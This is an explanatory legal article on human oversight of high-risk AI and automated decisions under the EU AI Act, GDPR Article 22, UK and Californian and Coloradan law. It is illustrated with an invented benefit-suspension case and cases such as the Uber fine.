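# Human review of high-risk AI decisions, and who is accountable when AI agents act across data sources

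## High-risk decisions, AI agents and the people who review them

Human review of an AI decision means a person checks what an AI system has proposed or done and can change the result. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to sort applicants, estimate risks and look for fraud. Many laws require some form of human review when someone could lose or be denied a job, a loan or a benefit as a result. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, which requires human oversight of AI used in decisions it classes as high-risk.

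Rules of this kind are mostly designed for systems that give one answer about one person. Organisations now also give work to AI agents, which look up information in several sources, decide what to do next and do it. Someone who reviews an agent's proposal sees the last step in a series, and often nobody watched the earlier ones.

### What makes a decision high-risk

In ordinary speech, a high-risk decision is one that can seriously affect a person's health, safety or rights. Article 6 of the AI Act defines high-risk AI systems as a legal class, and a system can qualify in two ways. The first covers products that already need an outside safety check before sale, such as many medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, from biometrics and policing to schools and courts, and include uses in jobs, credit and benefits. A harmful use that is not on the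 list does not qualify under Annex III unless the EU amends it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go through the list with examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission interprets it.

*Annex III* lists AI recruitment systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. One of the European Commission's draft examples is a background-check system that combines an applicant's certificates, work history, online traces and (where the law allows) credit data, then gives the employer a rating of low, medium or high risk.

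Credit scoring is also on the high-risk list, even when the firm that computes the score passes it to someone else who decides on the loan or the flat. The credit entry has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

The entry on public benefits has no such exception. It covers systems that public authorities, or contractors working for them, use to judge who is eligible or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that only flags benefit claims for possible fraud before a human case handler takes over. The tool is still high-risk because a flag alone can cause a benefit to be delayed, suspended or refused. *Recital 58*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that benefits are singled out because recipients typically depend on them and are in a weak position relative to the authority that pays.

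A system's classification depends on the use its provider intends. Under the Act's definitions, set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A software company that sells a CV-screening program is a provider, and the supermarket chain that uses it to hire is a deployer. An agency that builds and runs its own system is both.

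A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human sign-off. The Act exempts tools that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, as long as they do not profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal traits or circumstances. The European Commission gives the example of two chatbots that help a case handler in a benefits office. The handler makes the final decision in both cases, but the chatbot that provides facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt, while the one that answers legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies is high-risk.

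A layperson might draw the line around high-risk systems differently. An AI system that sets the price of someone's health insurance is high-risk, but the European Commission reads the list as excluding one that checks whether the insurer has to pay a claim, although a refused claim may well hurt more than a high premium. The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026, but a later package of amendments, which the Commission's draft calls the AI Omnibus, delayed it by sixteen months.

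### Scoring models and agents

Most of the older thinking about human review concerns scoring models, which take facts about a person and return a number, such as a 7% chance of default or a fraud risk of 82 out of 100. Nothing happens to the person until someone acts on the number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes oversight of such systems as judging whether a single output is correct. Even that was difficult, because the techniques that made predictions more accurate also made them harder to explain.

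An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions through outside tools, with little human involvement along the way. A tool here is any software the agent can operate, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes agents, which take actions to pursue a goal, from systems that answer a question or prepare information for someone else.

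*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) breaks this down further. An agent splits a goal into smaller tasks, chooses their order and uses tools to carry them out. It does not need a person's approval for each step, though how much freedom it has varies a great deal between products. It changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email or editing a record, and it checks the result of each action and adjusts its plan.

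In recruitment, a scoring model ranks CVs, and a recruiter reads the ranking and calls candidates. By contrast, an agent of the kind Nannini and colleagues describe screens the CVs, ranks the candidates, books interviews through the company's calendar and drafts the rejection emails. A reviewer who wants to know whether a candidate was treated fairly then has to examine several actions, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce these intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

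Scoring models still exist, and an agent may well use one. The agent treats the score as one more data source, alongside any feed, database, inbox or website it reads. A score that a person used to weigh can then pass into the next step without anybody seeing it.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats agents as AI systems subject to the ordinary rules, with no separate legal category, and notes that people use the word inconsistently. The related term "agentic AI" often means several agents working together on a larger task, which is how the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes it. The European Commission's draft assesses linked agents as one system when they together serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting an eligibility decision across five agents.

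### In the loop and on the loop

When a human is "in the loop", no decision or action takes effect until a person has acted on it. When a human is "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Both terms have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons, and the European Commission's expert group on AI used them in its 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI.

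Writers often blur the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by asking what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process cannot produce a result without the person's contribution. A human on the loop can redirect the process, but it runs anyway. Suppose a caseworker does not respond to a proposed suspension of a claimant's payments. The claimant keeps getting paid if the rules require the caseworker's approval, but the payments stop after an hour if the rules only give the caseworker an hour to object.

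The labels apply to particular decisions, so both can apply to the same machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver overrules it. The same car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Similarly, an agent can read databases freely but need approval to stop a payment, in which case it "has a human in the loop" only when it stops a payment.

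A reviewer can also be in the loop and pay no attention. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine, but they add that a position in the process is worth little without the information, ability and authority to use it. The AI Act uses the term "human oversight" for a person's ability to understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk system. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject, change or reverse what the system proposed or did.

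The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has twice warned against expecting too much of human review. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a system that needs frequent human correction as badly designed and unfit for use until its makers have fixed it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that a system will automatically refer unusual cases to a person. A welfare system that finds a mismatch between income records and the income a person declared should alert a human operator, but it may continue processing the case if nobody built in a way to hand it over.

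Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The EDPS traces it partly to trust in the system's apparent expertise, especially where the system does difficult calculations or handles specialised data that the reviewer feels unqualified to question. The output also frames the choice, so a caseworker approaches a file already marked "suspend" differently from an unmarked one. If the caseworker then agrees mainly because a machine made the suggestion, the EDPS considers the decision equivalent to an automated one.

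### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

When people ask who is responsible for a decision that went wrong, they may mean accountability, moral responsibility or liability. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

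Moral responsibility, liability and accountability can fall on different parties even when no computer is involved. If the driver of a city council's van reads a text message at the wheel and hits a cyclist, the driver is morally responsible. The council is liable, because the law in many countries makes employers pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work. (The driver may be liable as well, but the council is better able to pay.) The council's head of transport was not driving and will not have to pay the cyclist, but she is accountable. She has to explain to the elected councillors why the council did nothing about phones in its vans, and they can dismiss her.

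An AI system adds more parties and makes it harder to see what each of them did. Some philosophers argue that it can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Regulators tend to focus first on the organisations involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Tech futures* report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their own systems. But the first new risk it lists is the difficulty of working out which organisation in an agent's supply chain holds which legal role.

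### An invented case: the suspended benefit

The following case is invented. A benefit agency uses an AI agent to check whether people who receive a payment are still entitled to it. A software company developed the agent and sells it under its own name, so the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

The agent reads four data sources for each claimant. A national payroll feed, which another public body runs, lists the wages that employers report. A bank feed shows the money going into and out of the claimant's account. A private vendor supplies a fraud score. The fourth source is the documents the claimant has uploaded.

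One month the payroll feed attaches another person's wages to a claimant's record. The claimant has no such job and is still entitled to the full payment. The vendor's scoring model uses the same payroll record, so the claimant's fraud score also rises. The agent treats the record of undeclared wages and the higher fraud score as two independent confirmations that the claimant is hiding income, and it proposes to suspend the payment.

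Under the agency's rules, a suspension takes effect only when a caseworker approves it, so there is a human in the loop. The caseworker who receives this proposal clears 40 cases an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The caseworker approves the proposal, and the payment stops.

The agency's file now shows that a person approved a suspension that should never have happened. What would have made that approval a real review? Who is accountable for the suspension: the caseworker, the agency, the company that developed the agent, the vendor that sold the score, or the public body that put someone else's wages on the claimant's record?

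## When the law counts a decision as made by a machine alone

In the invented case, a caseworker had 90 seconds to review the file before approving the suspension. Several laws give people extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, so whether the claimant has those rights depends partly on whether the 90-second review counts as human involvement. The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It covers any software that processes personal data, from a simple formula to an AI agent.

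### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, a machine made it alone, and its effects are significant enough.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice reads the word broadly, and a step before the final yes or no can qualify.

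The threshold for how much a decision has to matter is clearer. In 2017 the EU's national data protection authorities adopted joint guidelines on automated decisions, which they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by denying a benefit that the law grants, such as child or housing benefit. Decisions about loans, jobs, university places or medical care can be similarly significant, but most targeted advertising is not. The suspended payment in the invented case clearly meets the threshold.

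Article 22 is worded as a right, but the authorities read it as a prohibition, as the Court of Justice did in 2023. An organisation can therefore break the rule even if nobody has complained.

An organisation may let a machine decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. "Necessary" is meant strictly, and convenience is not enough. Under the guidelines, however, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Public agencies mostly rely on legal authorisation. Germany's tax code, for instance, lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by machine unless something in the case calls for an official.

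When an organisation relies on the exception for contracts or consent, the person can demand that a human intervenes, put their own side and contest the decision. If the exception rests on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

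People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough.

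Under these safeguards, a human intervenes only after the machine has decided, and only if the person affected asks. This differs from human involvement in the decision itself, which takes the decision outside Article 22. A bank that rejects loan applications automatically and lets customers appeal to a member of staff is still making decisions by machine alone. It therefore needs one of the three exceptions, and the appeal is one of the safeguards it must provide.

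### From 1978 to the Digital Omnibus

The rule dates back to France's data protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. The ban was weaker for public authorities and private firms, which could use such a profile as long as it was not the *sole* basis of a decision, and the word "sole" has defined the rule's scope ever since.

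The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted the idea in Article 15, which covered automated evaluations of things like creditworthiness, reliability and performance at work. In a revised draft three years earlier, the European Commission had expressed concern that a computer's result looked objective and beyond dispute, so a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This is a fair description of automation bias. But the resulting rule applied only where no human decision-maker was involved, so it did not cover the situation the Commission had described.

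The GDPR replaced the directive and added an exception for explicit consent, a restriction on sensitive data and an express right to human intervention, but it kept the word "solely".

Article 22 may change again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, from the trade news site PPC Land, the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions for allowing automated decisions. It would also make explicit that an organisation may decide by machine alone even when a person could have made the decision.

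The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, seems to have had doubts. Its first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports, and any line of the text can still change until the two institutions agree. So Article 22 has not changed so far. (The amendments that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties were a separate part of the omnibus and are already law.)

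### When a person's part is too small to count

A decision can count as "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person handled the case. Under the 2017 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply a machine's output without any real influence on the result. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

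The caseworker's review in the invented case may well fall short of this standard. The caseworker has the authority to refuse a suspension, but 90 seconds is hardly enough to consider data from four sources. If the caseworker approves nearly everything the agent proposes, a court could well find that the agent decides alone. The agency would then have to identify a law that authorises automated suspensions and the safeguards it contains.

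The Court of Justice addressed the problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights of the individual factors secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because it only informs banks, and banks decide on loans.

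The Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The bank would owe the customer an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would not have to.

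The ruling extends Article 22 to firms that never deal with the people they affect. It does not settle how much a decision must depend on a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that rejects 98% of applicants below a certain score presumably draws strongly on it, but it is harder to say whether a bank does if it rejects 60% of them after looking at their income and savings. The seller of the score cannot easily tell either, because the answer depends on how its customers use the score.

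If the agency in the invented case had suspended everyone with a fraud score above 80, the score's vendor would probably have made an automated decision each time it sent out a higher score. But the agent also considered the payroll record, so the vendor could argue that its score was only one of two reasons for the suspension, even though both rest on the same incorrect wage figures.

Authorities and courts elsewhere have also applied Article 22 to credit checks. As PPC Land reports, Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under the article. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

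### The fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, the biggest penalty under Article 22 so far. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it flagged the driver for possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were locked out. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions, which is a separate breach.

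The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which passed their complaints to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It investigated incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board, although *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives the period as 2020 to 2022.

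Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes software that suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Both depend on the driver's intentions. A driver may have taken a detour because a road was closed, which a person could have found out by asking.

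Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling yet. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied that software had ever permanently removed drivers with low ratings, contradicting the authority's finding. Gore-Langton reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, which suggests it once did, though the wording may be the reporter's. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover, which PPC Land calculates at about 1.85%. The maximum is 4%.

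Part of Uber's defence is that drivers can dispute a suspension. This does not help much under Article 22, since a later appeal does not change how the original decision was made. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives "the complete absence of human intervention" as the reason for treating the deactivations as automated. That makes this an easy case in law, whatever the appeal court decides about the facts, so the fine does not show how much human review is enough.

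In an earlier Dutch case, several Uber drivers had lost their accounts over suspected fraud, and Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2023 and found that the human role was not much more than symbolic. Uber had shown too little about what its reviewers did and how qualified they were. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that its reviewers played a real part in the decision.

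### The UK allows more, with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, with effect from 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines "solely", whose meaning had been unclear. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling. The definition puts into statute roughly what the 2017 guidelines said about token review.

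More importantly, the UK no longer prohibits most automated decisions. Article 22B still strictly limits decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation may automate other decisions if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it and let them contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the government could change which decisions are treated as solely automated without a new act of Parliament.

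The ICO largely decides how organisations should apply the definition. Under its established guidance on AI, reviewers should play an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and weigh that recommendation along with other factors. The ICO's draft guidance on the new articles, which it put out for consultation in spring 2026, is based on the same idea that the person must actually influence the outcome.

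The ICO has found that some recruiters make decisions by machine alone without recognising it. Suppose that software ranks 300 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. Nobody looks at the other 280, so the ranking alone determines the outcome for those applicants. The recruiter may still feel, with some justification, that a person chose who gets an interview.

### California and Colorado

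California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. From 1 January 2027, they apply to businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, which are those about loans and other financial services, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. The rules cover larger businesses but not public agencies, so the one in the invented case would not have to follow them. A business must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how the technology reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out.

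California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output "without human involvement". California defines human involvement in more detail than the EU or the UK does. The reviewer has to "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision", and has to "review and analyze" that output along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. The reviewer also needs "the authority to make or change the decision" based on this analysis.

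A recruiter who can overrule a ranking would fail this test if they did not know what it measures, as would one who understands the ranking but never opens a CV. The definition does not mention time, but a reviewer can hardly analyse a file in a few seconds.

An earlier draft of California's rules went further, also covering technology that a business used as a key factor in a human's decision. The agency dropped this in 2025, after businesses complained that the draft was too broad. Businesses also generally don't have to offer an opt-out if they let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

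Colorado took a different approach in its AI Act of 2024, which applied to systems that made an important decision or were a "substantial factor" in making it. The Act would have covered a score that could alter the outcome, even if a conscientious person made the final decision. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law still covers technology that materially influences a decision, so a business in Colorado cannot avoid it merely by having a person decide.

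### The incentive to add a person

In the EU, the UK and California, an organisation can avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a person to the decision, which can be cheap. Suppose the caseworker in the invented case costs the agency €30 an hour and approves 40 cases an hour. Human approval then costs 75 cents per case. If that approval counts as human involvement under the law, the agency no longer needs a law authorising automated suspensions or the special safeguards that such a law requires.

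In the EU, an organisation escapes a prohibition with three exceptions if its decision doesn't count as made by a machine alone. In the UK, where most automated decisions are now legal, the main benefit is not having to provide the safeguards. An honest British firm may find it easier to admit that its software makes the decisions and to handle the appeals. The Commission's proposal for Article 22 would probably push the EU in the same direction.

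Perversely, a human's involvement can leave the person affected with fewer rights. A claimant whose payment was stopped by a machine alone may be able to demand that a human look at the case, but has no such right under these rules if a tired caseworker approved the suspension, because a human has supposedly looked at it already. The claimant is then worse off unless the caseworker's review protected them at least as well as the safeguards it replaced.

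It is also hard for the claimant to find out how much a person was involved in the decision. The suspension letter may well carry a caseworker's name, but it need not show how long the caseworker spent on the file or how often caseworkers reject the agent's proposals. The agency has those figures, and regulators can demand them, but usually only after somebody has complained. Many people do not know they have anything to complain about. In a survey by the Dutch authority, cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

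A law can remove the incentive to add a human reviewer just to avoid its rules by covering every system that influences an important decision, as Colorado's does. This brings far more software under the law, including tools that help careful people decide well. A law can instead keep the exemption for decisions that involve a person but make it hard to qualify for. That requires a demanding definition of human involvement, which California has, and someone to check that it is met. The EU's AI Act applies human oversight duties to high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision.

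### What governs a decision once a person makes it

The rest of the GDPR still applies to decisions that fall outside Article 22, including the duty to keep personal data accurate. The payroll record in the invented case was inaccurate. Employers and lenders also have to obey discrimination law. Public authorities have further duties, and in the UK one of the most relevant comes from a dispute about grammar schools.

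In 1976 the newly elected council of Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools. The council then had little time to choose pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew that the teachers might refuse to help, but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

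*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies this duty of inquiry to AI. The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if an AI system largely shaped the outcome. Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty still binds the authority in such cases. If officials rely on a system's recommendation, they should inquire into the facts of the individual case and into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much they must inquire depends on the statute they are applying and on how heavily they rely on the system.

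If the invented agency were British, its position would resemble the education secretary's. The caseworker knew that the payroll feed showed undeclared wages, but had not found out whether they were the claimant's. On Huq's argument, the agency should also have asked about the system, such as how often the payroll feed attaches wages to the wrong person and whether the fraud score draws on the same feed. A caseworker with 90 seconds cannot answer either question, but the agency could have answered both before it started using the agent.

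The duty to inquire has limits. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. Even if more inquiries would have been sensible, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that such a forgiving standard is adequate when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts look more closely where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a system's recommendation, information about the system's reliability becomes so central that it would be irrational to decide without it.

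Huq's reading would be easier for courts to apply, since they would not need to invent a new test, but it leaves claimants with a lot to prove. To show that the agency knew too little about its AI agent, a claimant first has to learn that the agency used one, and Article 22C does not require the agency to disclose this if a caseworker was meaningfully involved.

The courts have sometimes been stricter. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent ruling on the detention of migrants, which suggests that the duty to inquire can be heavier than lawyers had thought. *Balajigari* (2019), an older immigration case, is closer to the suspended benefit. The Home Office had turned down migrants who wanted to settle in the UK because the earnings they had declared to it did not match their tax records, which officials took as a sign of dishonesty. The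 Court of Appeal held that officials should first have told the applicants what they suspected and given them a chance to explain. A British claimant whose payroll record showed someone else's wages could make the same argument, whether a caseworker or an AI agent had spotted the mismatch.

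## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act treats the agent as high-risk whoever makes the final decision, although the caseworker's approval may mean that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to the invented agency. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, the agent's provider will have to build it so that people can oversee it, and the agency will have to choose people who are able to do so.

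### What the provider has to build

Article 14 mostly concerns the provider. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Even thorough testing before release does not satisfy this requirement.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. A caseworker who approves the agent's proposals without reading them is arguably misusing it in a foreseeable way.

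Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the invented case, the software company could make the agent show the employer's name from the payroll feed next to the job the claimant declared. It could also tell the agency to phone claimants before suspending their payments. Either way, the provider has to work out the measures, though it may know little about how a benefits office runs.

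Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
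- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The caseworker in the invented case can refuse a suspension, and may have heard about automation bias on a training course. The other abilities are doubtful. A caseworker who does not know that the fraud score draws on the payroll record will mistake one warning for two and misread the output. Stopping the agent altogether is presumably a manager's job, and it is unclear what a safe state would be for an agent stopped halfway through suspending a batch of payments.

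Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. An on-screen warning might formally satisfy this requirement, and the article does not require the provider to show that overseers resist the bias.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission gives the example of matching a fugitive's gait against camera footage from transport hubs. A passport gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport does not count.

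If two reviewers each wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both confirm only one false match in a hundred. Their mistakes are probably not independent, because a face that resembles the suspect's will tend to fool both. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are some of the most obvious uses of the technology. No other high-risk use requires a second person, so one caseworker is enough to stop a benefit.

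### What the deployer has to add

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The agency is therefore partly responsible for oversight, and cannot blame the software company if the agency assigns the work to a temporary employee with no experience of payroll records.

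The provision does not mention time. "Necessary support" could well include enough time to do the job, but the next paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Much therefore depends on the provider's instructions, which the deployer has to follow. If the software company's instructions called for a ten-minute review of each suspension, the agency would be breaking the Act by allowing 90 seconds. If they set no minimum, the agency could argue that it may decide the pace of work itself.

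Software companies have a reason not to set a minimum review time. At the caseworker's €30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs €5, while a 90-second one costs 75 cents. An agency choosing between two similar products would notice the difference.

### When the duties start

These requirements are not enforceable yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III uses were due to start, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I start on 2 August 2028.

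Systems already in use may have much longer to comply. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before a cut-off date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that leaves its old credit-scoring model unchanged might therefore never have to meet Article 14. The draft gives the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, but it was written before the Omnibus took effect, and the cut-off has presumably moved with the start date.

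This option is temporary for public authorities. Under the rules set out in the draft, providers and deployers of systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. If the invented agency is already using its agent, it could have until then to arrange proper oversight, though a significant redesign would bring the deadline forward. Companies that sell agents often replace the underlying language model, and it isn't clear whether that would count as a significant change.

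### Why adding a person or splitting the system does not help

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026 and open for comment until 23 July, cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, and these should cover oversight in more detail. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version of the classification guidelines by the end of the year, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

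A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human sign-off. As the European Commission points out, the Act requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

The exemption for systems that play only a minor part in a decision is in Article 6(3), known as the filter. A system on the Annex III list qualifies if its purpose meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
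- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report. It must not produce a materially different result.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An agency could use such a system to check whether its officials have treated similar claims alike.
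- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions.

In the Commission's reading, the system does not materially influence the outcome in any of these cases. A system that scores or ranks people's files goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends how to decide a case does more than prepare for the decision. The bar on profiling probably rules out an exemption for the invented agent, since the fraud score it uses evaluates how likely a claimant is to be dishonest.

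Providers apply the filter themselves, and must document their reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database. An authority can later examine the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

Human involvement can help a provider show that the system's task is minor. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. It is exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A case handler with 90 seconds will read only the summary, which may well then decide the outcome. But the provider classifies the system by its intended use before anyone has used it, so the system can be exempt even if the required review never happens.

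A provider might also try to split one system into several that look harmless. Suppose the software company sells its agent as four modules, one each to fetch the payroll and bank records, turn the claimant's documents into text, compare the figures, and draft the proposal to suspend. On their own, the first two look like narrow procedural tools. The European Commission would still assess all four as one system, as it does with linked agents, because together they materially influence a decision about an individual. Any exemptions for single modules would no longer apply.

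A module can still qualify for the filter if it is separable and does not feed into the assessment of an individual case. The document converter does not qualify because the agent relies on its text. The Commission treats a tool that only identifies which office should handle a claim as outside the benefits entry altogether.

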